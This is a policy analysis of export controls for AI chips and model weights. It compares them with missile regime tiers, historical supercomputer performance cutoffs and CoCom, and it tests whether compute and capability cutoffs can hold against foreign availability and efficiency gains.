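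A rough calculation suggests that the 10% test would not have applied to exchanges on this scale. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 fragments of text, the total would be 32 billion. A large language model may train on 15 trillion fragments, so even if one student model had used every exchange once, they would have made up about 0.2% of its training. A count of operations doesn't capture the large effect that a small amount of well-chosen data can have late in training.

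Entry 4E091 also excluded published weights, and all three companies have released open-weight models. If one of them had distilled Claude and published the resulting weights, the entry would not have covered the new model, however much of Claude's ability it had gained. The provision on distillation could have restrained companies that kept their models private and followed American law, but it was of little use against the conduct Anthropic alleged.

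### The argument over open weights

Critics of a control like 4E091 can argue that it restricts almost nothing because it excludes open weights. A developer would have needed a licence to send a closed model to one hospital in a country outside the partner list, but could have published the weights for everyone, including the Chinese military, without a licence. The rule also stated that nothing in its conditions for data centres should prevent intentional publication.

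BIS replied that, as of January 2025, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged the best closed models to be more powerful. It also thought that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. For example, small companies had used open-weight models to build translation tools, and independent researchers could study the models' safety. BIS promised to keep watching the risks and did not rule out acting later.

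A more basic reply is that export controls cannot restrict access to a file that is already public. Requiring a licence for a model that anyone can download would burden law-abiding exporters without keeping the model from anyone. This seems right for existing open-weight models. The control then protects only the lead that closed models have over open ones, which is now a matter of months.

The reply is weaker for an unreleased model, because a government could still require a licence and the developer could still keep the weights private. Export law usually exempts publication, but BIS makes an exception for encryption software, which it controls because of what the software does, not the information it contains. The same reasoning could apply to weights. Such a rule would probably face a free-speech challenge in American courts, as the encryption controls did in the 1990s, and it would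 not stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model.

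## Deciding what each tier permits

In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming denial for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China but left the licensing cutoff for chips at 4,800 TPP. A cutoff only sorts items into groups. The strictness of the control depends on what officials must do with each group, which a government can change without changing the cutoff.

The MTCR attaches several consequences to its tiers. Each addresses a particular concern about missiles, and not all of these concerns apply to chips or weights.

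### From presumed denial to a flat ban

For Category I items, the MTCR Guidelines set a strong presumption of denial "regardless of their purpose". Purpose is a poor guide because a rocket that launches satellites can also carry a warhead, and a buyer can change the use after delivery. Tom Karako, in his critical history of the regime for CSIS, adds that governments seeking missiles were capable of disguising their plans as civilian projects, from farm implements to medical prosthetics. Officials would often fail if they had to prove that a buyer was lying, and the presumption lets them refuse without making that accusation.

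It also allows rare exceptions, on two conditions. The recipient's government must make binding commitments about how it will use the item and who else may receive it. The supplier's government must take responsibility for every step needed to ensure the item is used only as stated. The second condition makes approval a burden for the government that grants it. If only the recipient were responsible, the supplier could profit from the sale and blame the recipient for any misuse.

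The only exports the Guidelines prohibit outright are production facilities for Category I items. Speier told the senators in 1997 that it makes no sense for a non-proliferation regime to create new suppliers. A country with its own missile factory no longer needs to import missiles, and it can sell the ones it makes to buyers that the original supplier would have refused. The 1983 working group also reasoned that a country unable to buy complete missiles or plants would have to assemble its missiles from smaller parts, which is difficult.

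Category II gets case-by-case review because most of its items have ordinary industrial customers. A presumption of denial for ball bearings, for example, would block a lot of trade and stop few missiles. The Guidelines list six factors for officials to weigh, including the recipient's missile and space programmes, how much the item would add to a delivery system, and the risk that terrorists will get hold of it. The presumption of denial still applies if the government judges that the buyer wants the item, or a missile of any size, to deliver weapons of mass destruction. That judgement depends on evidence about the buyer's intentions, and a government that is keen on the sale may be slow to look for it.

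Case-by-case review also allows two governments to decide differently on the same order. If one refuses, its manufacturer loses the business and a competitor abroad may pick it up. According to CSIS, the no-undercut policy exists to remove the temptation to take sales that another member has refused. The policy only calls for consultation, but a government that wants to approve the sale must at least discuss it with the one that refused.

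### An illustrative set of AI tiers

The table below applies these consequences to AI. It is only an illustration, and no government has adopted it.

| Missile item | Consequence | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Production facilities for Category I | No exports | Machines for making advanced chips |
| Complete Category I systems | Strong presumption of denial | Very large clusters of AI chips; weights of the strongest closed models |
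| Category II items | Case-by-case review | Less capable AI chips; small orders of advanced ones |
| Unlisted items for a weapons programme | Licence required because of the use | Any chips or computing services for such a programme |

Chipmaking equipment looks like the closest match. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* explains that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make cutting-edge AI chips. A country with these machines and the skill to run them could make AI chips for itself and for export. In 2023 the Netherlands introduced a licence requirement for previously uncontrolled chipmaking equipment, and Japan announced one for 23 types of equipment.

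The missile ban applies to every destination, including friendly countries. The same ban on lithography machines would cut off the factories in Taiwan that make Nvidia's chips. An AI version would therefore have to name the countries it covers, and would lose the simplicity of the original. The MTCR's seven founders could accept a ban without exceptions more easily because they already had their own aerospace industries.

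A missile is one item on one licence application, but an AI cluster arrives in many shipments, often from several sellers. The MTCR stops buyers from collecting a missile in pieces by putting major parts, such as rocket stages, in Category I. A single AI chip is too minor a part of a cluster to restrict in the same way, so officials need to keep a running total of each buyer's chips instead.

Under the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have let each recipient outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau receive up to 26,900,000 TPP of advanced chips (about 1,700 H100s) per calendar year without a licence. The limit covered shipments from all exporters combined. Because no exporter could know what its competitors had shipped, the recipient had to certify that the new order would not take it over the limit.

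A no-undercut promise would be most useful for equipment that more than one country makes. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, but Nikon and Canon in Japan also sell older types. If the Dutch government refused an order for one of these older machines, a Japanese company might be able to fill it. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly reached a deal on chipmaking equipment, but they haven't published its terms, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes such a promise.

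### Weights as both system and factory

The strongest closed weights fit two rows of the table. Once loaded onto enough chips, they do the dangerous work themselves, as a complete missile does. But their holder can also copy them for others and train them into new versions, which is more like owning a factory. Officials can approve rare exports if they treat the weights as a system, but none if they treat them as a factory.

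Speier's reason for the factory ban applies to any recipient that fully controls a model's weights, because that recipient can then supply others. A fair objection is that the skills and machines in a missile factory carry over to the next missile, while a set of weights provides only one model and whatever the holder can adapt from it. Training a better model from scratch still takes many chips, a lot of data and experienced engineers.

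The Guidelines ban exports of production facilities, but they require only that design and production technology get as much scrutiny as the equipment itself. Speier described the ban more broadly, as also covering complete production technology. Model weights are information, so a rule that copied the Guidelines word for word might leave them outside the ban, while one based on Speier's description could include them.

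The Diffusion Rule treated weights more like a system. It presumed denial for companies from outside the United States and its 18 partner countries. But a company from a partner country could keep controlled weights almost anywhere except Macau or an arms-embargoed country, if the facility met certain security requirements. Who held the weights and how well they were secured therefore mattered more than where they were stored.

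Drafters could use that distinction. When a developer stores weights in a foreign data centre that it runs and guards itself, the file crosses a border but nobody else becomes able to supply the model. Officials could review such transfers under a presumption of denial and allow well-protected sites. Giving the file to a customer who can copy it would fall under the flat ban. Most customers would lose little, because they could still use the model through an API. The ban would most affect customers such as defence ministries, which may not want to depend on a foreign company to keep a system running.

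The MTCR's rule on incorporated items would help control products that contain a model. Under it, a server sold with a controlled model on it would face the same presumption of denial as the model itself, unless the seller showed that the buyer could never extract the weights. This would be hard to show, since the buyer can keep the machine for years and take it apart.

### Sorting by country

MTCR members get no special right to one another's technology. The MTCR says that membership creates "no entitlement to obtain technology from another Partner" and no obligation to supply it. The Diffusion Rule used cutoffs to decide which items needed a licence, but the outcome depended largely on the recipient's country. Perkins Coie sets out its three tiers:

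| Countries | Advanced chips | Controlled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: the United States and 18 partners | Generally no licence, if the buyer signs a certificate | Generally no licence, if storage is secure |
| Tier 2: all other countries | Presumed approval up to a national quota, then denial | Presumed denial |
| Tier 3: Macau and arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia | Presumed denial | Presumed denial |

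BIS gave two criteria for the top tier. A country's government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and its companies had to be likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. The top tier included Spain and Italy but left out Poland, Portugal and Greece, although all five belong to both NATO and the European Union. The criteria alone don't make clear why BIS separated them.

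Each Tier 2 country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A country could double its quota by giving the US government assurances about protecting the chips. Companies that passed a security review had allowances that didn't count towards the national quota. For a company from a Tier 2 country, the allowance in each country where it operated began at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rose to 5.064 billion in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. The quota therefore mainly limited buyers that could not or would not meet BIS's security conditions.

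The MTCR has no quotas, but quotas make more sense for chips, where quantity matters more. BIS set the company allowances about 12 months behind the cluster sizes it expected the most advanced models to need. Approved companies from Tier 1 could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside Tier 1 countries, and no more than 7% in any one non-Tier 1 country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

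Even the basic quota was large compared with the rule's cutoff for weights. If a country ran 50,000 H100s in one cluster at 40% of their 16-bit peak, it would reach that cutoff of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. BIS said it wanted Tier 2 countries to be able to develop any model "short of the frontier", and it expected the frontier to keep moving. The quota was thus a way to preserve a lead, while BIS had justified the weights cutoff partly by the dangers it expected from models of that size.

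Sorting countries into tiers offends those placed in the lower tiers. When BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it said in a release quoted by Kharon that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The MTCR avoids this problem because its tiers sort items, so a refusal need not imply anything about the buyer.

A recipient's nationality is also easier to disguise than a missile's range. A Chinese company can open a subsidiary in Malaysia and order chips from there. US rules classify the subsidiary by where its parent is headquartered, but the exporter has to find out who the parent is. Quartz (2026) describes questions about whether Chinese AI companies had used overseas subsidiaries to acquire advanced Nvidia chips without the required licences.

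BIS continued to sort by recipient after it dropped the three tiers. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and the four other countries it singled out for diversion risk, but Morrison Foerster notes that the rule excludes sales to qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. A data centre in Malaysia may therefore need a licence for chips that one owned by a qualifying US company can buy without a licence.

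American allies would find it hard to copy rules that target a whole country. Most base their export controls on multilateral regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its founding document says it will not be "directed against any state or group of states". According to CSIS, allies can generally add items to their own control lists, but most cannot aim a restriction at one whole country. They can therefore adopt an item-based rule more easily, even if every government involved has the same country in mind.

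### Exceptions for friends

Karako wants missile rules to depend much more on the recipient. Karako thinks separating good rockets from bad ones requires a judgement about "actors and intentions, rather than physics". Close allies would get a strong presumption of approval instead of the presumption of denial, while controls on rivals would stay. Karako would keep the no-undercut policy and use the Annex as a guide to what countries of concern should not receive.

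One argument is that refusing allies has backfired. Turkey, South Korea and Israel built up their own drone or missile industries, and China won customers without imposing the conditions on use that Washington would have required. Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktar drones when Russia invaded in February 2022, and Karako blames this on MTCR restrictions on American drones. Karako also argues that allies without enough conventional missiles may start to want nuclear weapons, so a strict missile rule could encourage the nuclear proliferation it was meant to prevent.

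The first argument against exceptions is that technology given to friendly countries spreads to others. In an example from Karako's own history, Taiwan tested the Ching Feng in 1978, a ballistic missile allegedly derived from American Lance technology and from designs that Israel had passed on.

Friendly status can also outlast the behaviour that earned it. The United States kept Russia out of the MTCR in 1994 because of its exports, then supported its entry in 1995. According to public reports listed in Speier's testimony, whose accuracy Speier could not guarantee, Russian guidance equipment reached Iraq within months, Armenia received 24 to 32 Scud missiles, and Iran got help with missile production. American law exempted exports from sanctions if a member government had approved them, and the regime had no procedure for expelling a member. Russia was never the kind of ally Karako has in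 mind, but the episode shows how hard it can be to withdraw a privilege once granted.

Other suppliers may claim the same freedom. If the United States exempts its allies, Russia can exempt its own, and the regime has no neutral way to distinguish between the two exemptions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the 2020 American decision to loosen the rules for some drones drew similar criticism for creating more ways around the regime's intent.

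Karako's argument is stronger for finished weapons than for factories. A supplier that sells missiles can set conditions on each delivery and stop deliveries if the buyer breaks them. It loses most of that influence once the buyer can make its own missiles. Yet Karako would also help Japan and Australia produce Tomahawk cruise missiles or hypersonic weapons, a step the Biden administration's January 2025 easing of missile exports to certain partners did not allow.

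A trusted government is less likely to misuse an AI model or pass it on, but thieves can still steal the weights from its data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that some risk of theft or diversion remains even when the technology goes to an approved company in an allied country with strong export controls. An exception for trusted countries would therefore need security conditions as well as a list of eligible countries.

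### Catch-all controls on AI

Some dangerous exports will fall below the tiers wherever drafters set them. Under the MTCR's catch-all rule, an exporter of an unlisted item needs permission if its government has warned it that the item may be for a system that delivers weapons of mass destruction. An exporter that learns this on its own must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

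American law has a similar rule for almost any item that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. On the day it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, BIS (2025) issued a policy statement on how its catch-all controls apply to training AI models. The statement describes three activities that may need a licence:

- exporting advanced chips to a company, such as a cloud provider, that will use them to train models for customers headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau
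- switching chips that a provider already has to such training
- supporting such training as an American person or company, for instance through a contract or a job

In each case, the licence requirement depends on knowledge that the model will serve a weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence purpose. The statement sets no minimum amount of computing, so even a small training run can count. Companies may not avoid the requirement by deliberately not asking questions. BIS can also add a foreign company to its Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if the company has broken no rule. Listing restricts what others may export to the company.

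A model's purpose is hard to determine. If a missile factory orders a machine tool, the customer's name alone may raise suspicion. A training run for a general-purpose language model can look the same whether the customer plans to sell a chatbot or serve an intelligence agency, and the customer may not decide until training ends. The catch-all is therefore most useful against known military customers and models built for a specialised purpose.

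The remote-access rule of November 2026 partly avoids this problem, because the exporter needs a licence above the rule's computing cutoff whether or not it knows of any weapons use. Below the cutoff, the catch-all still applies to known weapons and military-intelligence work. The MTCR combines its capability and intent tests in much the same way.

The May 2025 statement covers only training, so it doesn't address a customer who rents chips to run a downloaded open-weight model. The general rule on weapons of mass destruction could still require a licence if the exporter knew what the customer was doing.

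BIS has also used end-use controls far more broadly. In October 2022 it required licences for items that would help produce advanced chips in China, whoever would use the chips. It told Americans that supporting such production could amount to supporting weapons of mass destruction, which CSIS calls a novel judgement. A catch-all that covers a whole industry doesn't depend on evidence about a particular buyer. Allies would struggle to adopt it because their end-use controls, with the possible exception of the European Union's, are limited to weapons of mass destruction and military uses. They could already act against a training run for a weapons laboratory, but in most cases they would need a different legal basis to restrict an ordinary Chinese AI company.

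## Testing whether a cutoff can be held

Refusing an export licence accomplishes little if the buyer can get a comparable item from another country (officials call this foreign availability) or assemble one from goods that need no licence. US officials faced both problems in their controls on supercomputers, the closest earlier case of a fixed cutoff for computing power. They raised the cutoff almost a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002, then replaced the unit of measurement in 2006.

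### Supercomputer cutoffs from 1984 to 2002

During the Cold War, the United States, Japan and most NATO members coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, added a joint arrangement that also covered sales to non-communist countries. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments, explains that the two governments at first controlled about ten machines by name. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a numerical definition that, like the 2022 chip cutoff, was based on a specific product. The number it chose was the peak speed of the Cray-1, a computer from 1976.

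In 1991 the two governments switched to a cutoff of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). MTOPS is the unit of composite theoretical performance (CTP), which exporters calculated from a computer's hardware without running any program. CTP covered floating-point and other operations and adjusted for the length of the numbers, much as TPP does for AI chips.

From 1996 the cutoff depended on the destination. The Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers, and the 50 countries in tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Israel. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces most of the changes below. The increases of 1994 and 2002 also appear in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) and the Federal Register (2002).

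| Announced | Cutoff (MTOPS) | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Supercomputers in general |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Supercomputers in general |
| January 1996 | 2,000 and 7,000 | Military and civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 and 12,300 | Military and civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
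| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

Ordinary commercial products drove many of these increases. The August 2000 cutoff was slightly above 26,000 MTOPS, the performance of an eight-processor machine that officials expected to be widely available within months. The 2002 cutoff matched the performance of a popular server with 32 Intel Itanium processors. By 2004, new desktop computers of the kind many people had at home reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. In 1996, a civilian buyer in China would have needed a licence to import a machine that powerful.

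### The two-bound test

Goodman and colleagues wanted a way of choosing the cutoff that other people could check and repeat. They argued that a defensible cutoff lies between two bounds:

- The lower bound is the performance of the most powerful computer that is too widely available to control. A cutoff below it burdens sellers without stopping buyers.
- The upper bound is the least performance that a dangerous use needs. A cutoff above it lets buyers have a computer good enough for that use.

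If the lower bound rises past the upper one, no cutoff can prevent that use.

The estimate of the lower bound was based on each computer's size, price and unit sales, whether resellers handled it, and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. It also took into account what Russia, China and India could build for themselves. It assumed that a widely sold model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it goes on sale.

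For the upper bound, they asked engineers on American military projects for the least powerful computer that could do their work. One group of uses began at about 7,000 MTOPS and included developing underwater listening equipment and processing radar images. Another began at about 10,000 MTOPS and included weather forecasts detailed enough for military operations.

| Year | Lower bound (MTOPS) | Room below the uses at 7,000 | Room below the uses at 10,000 |
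|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 2,800 | 5,800 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | 2,200 | 5,200 |
| 1997 (projected) | 7,600 | None | 2,400 |

A cutoff of 6,000 would have passed the test in 1995 and 1996. By 1997 no cutoff could have protected the uses at 7,000, though one of 9,000 would still have protected those at 10,000. The study predicted that the lower bound would exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade, and then no cutoff could protect the uses at 10,000 either. The controls could still continue, because faster computers also make new military uses possible, and some of those may lie above the lower bound.

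Many of the original reasons for the controls had disappeared by 1995. Goodman and colleagues concluded that nuclear weapons design and codebreaking could no longer justify them, because widely available computers were good enough for the basic work. The F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, was designed on a Cray computer rated at only 958 MTOPS.

Both bounds involve guesswork. The paper concedes that controllability is partly subjective and that some computers might escape control after one year instead of two. The upper bound came from American engineers, who had plenty of computing power. Scientists with poorer equipment may find methods that need less of it, in which case the real upper bound is lower.

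### How officials justified the cutoffs

The 1996 cutoffs only partly followed the study. The 7,000 cutoff for civilian buyers matched the level at which the first group of military uses began, but the 2,000 cutoff for military buyers was well below the level the study called uncontrollable. Officials could not explain how they had chosen the lower cutoff, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998).

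GAO also criticised the study for giving no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. GAO found that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from suppliers outside the United States without restrictions. Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had controls similar to the American ones. The case for a higher cutoff therefore rested on how easily forbidden buyers could get American computers, which nobody had measured. In one case, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid $8.5 million after 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

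The upper bound got even less attention. The Defense Department had not analysed what countries of concern could do with the newly decontrolled computers, because nobody had asked it to. Congress responded with a law requiring the president to justify each increase in the tier 3 cutoff. The justification had to cover foreign availability, all potential military uses at the new level and the effect of those uses on national security.

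Officials never fully complied. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the report for the August 2000 increase covered only 22 of 172 known military uses. The full list was in a follow-up to the Stanford study that the government had commissioned. GAO made similar complaints about the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, in *Export Controls* (2002), and about the new measure of 2006. Successive administrations showed that a certain level of computing was widely available but said little about how decontrolling it would affect security. Raising the cutoffs may still have been the right decision, since a control that can't work isn't worth keeping, however dangerous the use. But Congress was left unable to tell how much each increase reduced security.

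### Linking ordinary computers

The supercomputer cutoff applied to each machine separately, so a buyer could get around it by linking many smaller machines into a cluster. By 2000, people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the cutoff for tier 3 was 28,000. The fastest mass-market processors that August scored between 3,000 and 4,000, so in theory about 20 of them could reach 70,000. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had built a cluster. GAO called the controls "ineffective" because of clustering. Raising the cutoff to 70,000 would not have helped for long, because buyers could have added more machines.

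Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Some calculations are also hard to split among separate machines, and a rack of linked computers may be too heavy or too fragile for an aircraft. The controls could therefore still hinder some military uses even after they had failed to limit the total computing power a country could assemble.

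Developers of large AI models depend on clusters from the start. The November 2026 rule therefore adds up the chips a customer can use, which officials never did with supercomputers. This works only where American law applies to the chips, and the total can't include processors that a Chinese factory sells to a Chinese data centre.

### The new measure of 2006

In April 2006 the United States replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), which the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that CTP overrated cheap, mass-produced processors. Because these processors could do many operations on short numbers, CTP could make a computer look up to twice as capable at scientific work as it was.

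APP counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions per second, and multiplies the result by a weight. The weight is 0.9 for computers with vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for other computers. The new cutoff was 0.75 weighted trillion operations per second, so a vector computer reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and other computers at 2.5 trillion.

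Officials set this level partly because Chinese clusters built from mass-market parts were already among the 500 fastest computers. The change lifted controls on many of the machines that officials could not keep under control, and kept them on specialised machines from a few manufacturers. This was a sensible response to the lower bound, and a single threshold for all computers could not have done both.

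A performance measure can miss dangerous uses of computers that emerge after it is designed. In 2006, officials left operations on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers out of APP because counting them exaggerated a computer's scientific value. Those operations now make up most of the computation in training AI models, and TPP counts them.

### The test applied to AI chips

Gaming chips are the nearest modern equivalent of the computers whose export could not be controlled in 1995. Nvidia's RTX 4090 exceeds the American cutoff of 4,800 TPP, and it is small and sold in shops worldwide. Data-centre chips are easier to control because they are expensive and few companies make them, but some of those companies are Chinese. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,800. Measured by single-chip performance, the American cutoff is already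 below what China can make for itself.

China has had difficulty making enough AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 that year. Even if all of them had been 910Cs, their combined TPP would have equalled that of about 160,000 H100s, fewer chips than the largest American data centres hold. Kessler's estimate is well over a year old and came from the agency that enforces the controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of what CoCom's history implies for controls on China, mentions reports of equipment shortages and low yields at Chinese chipmakers. It also says Huawei has recovered from American sanctions, arguably stronger than before.

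Smuggling adds to the supply, but nobody knows by how much. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, "3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony", December 2026). Smuggled chips cost more and come without the maker's support, which matters most to a buyer who needs tens of thousands of them to work together.

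The upper bound is harder to find because no government has published an estimate of the minimum computation needed for a dangerous use of AI. Suppose it is 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the Diffusion Rule. If China put the equivalent of 160,000 H100s into one cluster and ran it at 40% of its 16-bit peak, it would reach that total in less than three weeks. At 10% of peak, it would take about ten weeks. On these figures, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound for China, and chip controls can't stop it from training at least one model with that much computation.

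The result is different for a country or group that cannot make advanced chips. It would have to buy or rent thousands of them, and the few companies that supply chips in such numbers can refuse. The controls may also still help keep a lead over China. A country with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users, even if it can complete a single large training run.

### The test applied to model weights

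For weights, the lower bound is the best open-weight model, since anyone can download it. Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models ("How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", December 2026). Epoch AI's "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026) found a longer lag for cybersecurity. The estimates measure different skills, so both can be right. A government worried about cyberattacks should use the cybersecurity figure.

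The upper bound is the least capable model that would give substantial help with a particular harm. If a closed model first reaches that level on 1 January, refusing to export it can keep the ability from spreading only until an open-weight model catches up, around 1 April with a three-month lag or in July with a six-month lag. Goodman and colleagues wanted officials to check the two bounds at least once a year. At the current lag, a cutoff for weights could become justified and then useless between two annual reviews.

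American law alone could do little to change this, even if it stopped exempting published weights. Raschka put the best American open-weight model about six months behind the closed ones, so the shorter lag of three months is due to a Chinese company. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, as they may for commercial reasons or on government orders, the lag would grow.

A rule against transferring unreleased weights could hold for longer than a rule for models already on sale, provided nobody steals them. The leading American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, so open-weight models must be further behind the unreleased models than behind those on sale.

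### Suppliers outside the MTCR

Foreign availability has been a problem for the MTCR for most of its history. North Korea obtained Soviet Scud missiles from Egypt, learned to copy them and was selling them to Iran by the late 1980s. It later supplied Syria and Libya, and sold Pakistan and Iran the technology for a larger missile. Iran has in turn supplied missiles to the Houthi movement in Yemen and, since 2022, attack drones to Russia. North Korea and Iran are not MTCR members, but Russia is, and it has bought weapons from both.

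Within a few years of the regime's founding, a buyer could get a Category I missile, the Scud, from North Korea, which was outside the regime. Under a strict reading of the two-bound test, the members should have raised or dropped the cutoff. They kept it, and they had a reasonable case for doing so. A missile sold by one isolated government is much harder to get than a computer sold in every shop. North Korea could make only a limited number of missiles, and its customers risked American sanctions and a quarrel with their neighbours.

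Other governments could also watch the deliveries. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a ship carrying 15 North Korean Scuds to Yemen. The United States let the ship go because it found no legal ground for seizing the cargo, which shows how little a voluntary regime can do about a sale between two outsiders. But because the sale was visible, the United States could press Yemen not to repeat it.

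A company that publishes model weights is a far more damaging outside supplier, because it can supply every buyer in the world at once, with no limit on stock and no shipment to stop. A single foreign publisher of an equally capable model is therefore enough to defeat a cutoff on weights. Chinese AI chips are more like North Korean missiles, because each one has to be manufactured and Chinese companies want most of them for themselves. A chip cutoff can hold despite some foreign supply, as long as that supply is small compared with what buyers want.

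### The value of delay

A control can fail the two-bound test and still slow a rival down. Goodman and colleagues thought it served American interests to make adversaries spend more money, effort and time getting the same technology. CoCom offers some evidence that controls can do this. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, that controls on Soviet electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Mountain was judging his own programme, but Philip Hanson, who studied how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology, also concluded that the CoCom embargo had probably held back Soviet military technology.

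It is uncertain how much of the lead came from the controls. The Soviet Union obtained a lot of Western technology through espionage, smuggling and purchases in third countries. In the best-known case, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold it milling machinery, and its submarines got quieter propellers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy was bad at using the technology it obtained. Chinese companies are much better at using foreign technology, so a lead of two to five years would be an optimistic forecast for AI.

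The value of a shorter delay depends on what others do with the time. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, three months would let its developer and the affected companies fix many of them before attackers have a similar tool. Three months would do little against a model that helps people make pathogens, because developing and stockpiling vaccines takes much longer. Officials who defend a cutoff because it buys time should say how long they expect the delay to last and which defence will be ready by then. Once the delay is over, this argument no longer supports refusing licences.

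Delay also has drawbacks, and these tend to grow. CoCom's members began with a short list of military goods, but American officials kept pressing to lengthen it, partly because civilian industry supports military power. Longer lists were harder to enforce and caused more quarrels with allies. *Hard Then, Harder Now* predicts the same pattern for the controls on China, which already cover far more companies and products than they did at first.

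### Objections to treating AI as a proliferation problem

Helen Toner of CSET rejects the comparison with weapons in "Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse" (April 2025). Toner argues that any given AI ability gets cheaper to reproduce after a leading company first achieves it, so keeping it from spreading would require ever more intrusive control over ordinary computers. Toner would instead use the time before an ability becomes widespread as an "adaptation buffer" in which to prepare. This position accepts the case for delay but gives up on denying access permanently. The short lag of open-weight models behind the leading models supports it.

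*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that the debate has focused on the wrong danger. Policymakers worry that AI might one day help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, while armed forces already use AI to watch people and select targets. Commercial models can assist with this because their developers trained them on large amounts of personal data. A training-compute cutoff exempts most such uses, and the models are already on sale. The paper recommends that developers stop training commercial models on personal data and that military systems be kept separate from those models.

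The objection about availability is strong for models that anyone can buy or download. But the paper goes too far when it argues that protecting weights is futile because attackers can reconstruct a model from its answers. Published attacks of this kind have recovered only small parts of large commercial models, and a student model trained on a teacher's answers is an imperfect copy. The paper's own proposal would also be difficult to carry out, because personal information appears throughout the web pages used to train language models.

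Missiles suit a policy of denial because almost nobody needs one for ordinary life. Hospitals, schools and shops have uses for a general-purpose AI model, so denying it to a whole country does much more harm to people who pose no threat. The missile comparison works better for AI systems with few legitimate users and few suppliers, such as a virus-design model whose developer has never published the weights.

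## Calculating how fast a compute cutoff ages

A cutoff written in training operations goes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer of them. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that first needed C₀ operations will need this many after t years:

C₀ / gᵗ

Suppose the first model able to do something dangerous took 10²⁶ operations to train, and officials set the cutoff there. If g is 3, then a year later another developer could match that model with 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and a year after that with 1.1 × 10²⁵. Both figures are below the cutoff, so neither of the later models would need a licence.

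The arithmetic is easy, but nobody knows g with any precision. Most published values lie between 3 and 60.

### Estimates of g

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Each evaluation measures how well a model predicts the next word in a standard collection of text. Models with more weights and more training data predict better, in a regular pattern known as a scaling law. The paper adds terms to this law that let each weight and each piece of data count for more every year, then fits the yearly growth to the scores. It finds that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. Halving every eight months makes g a little under 3.

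This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or work through problems and has become much more important since 2023.

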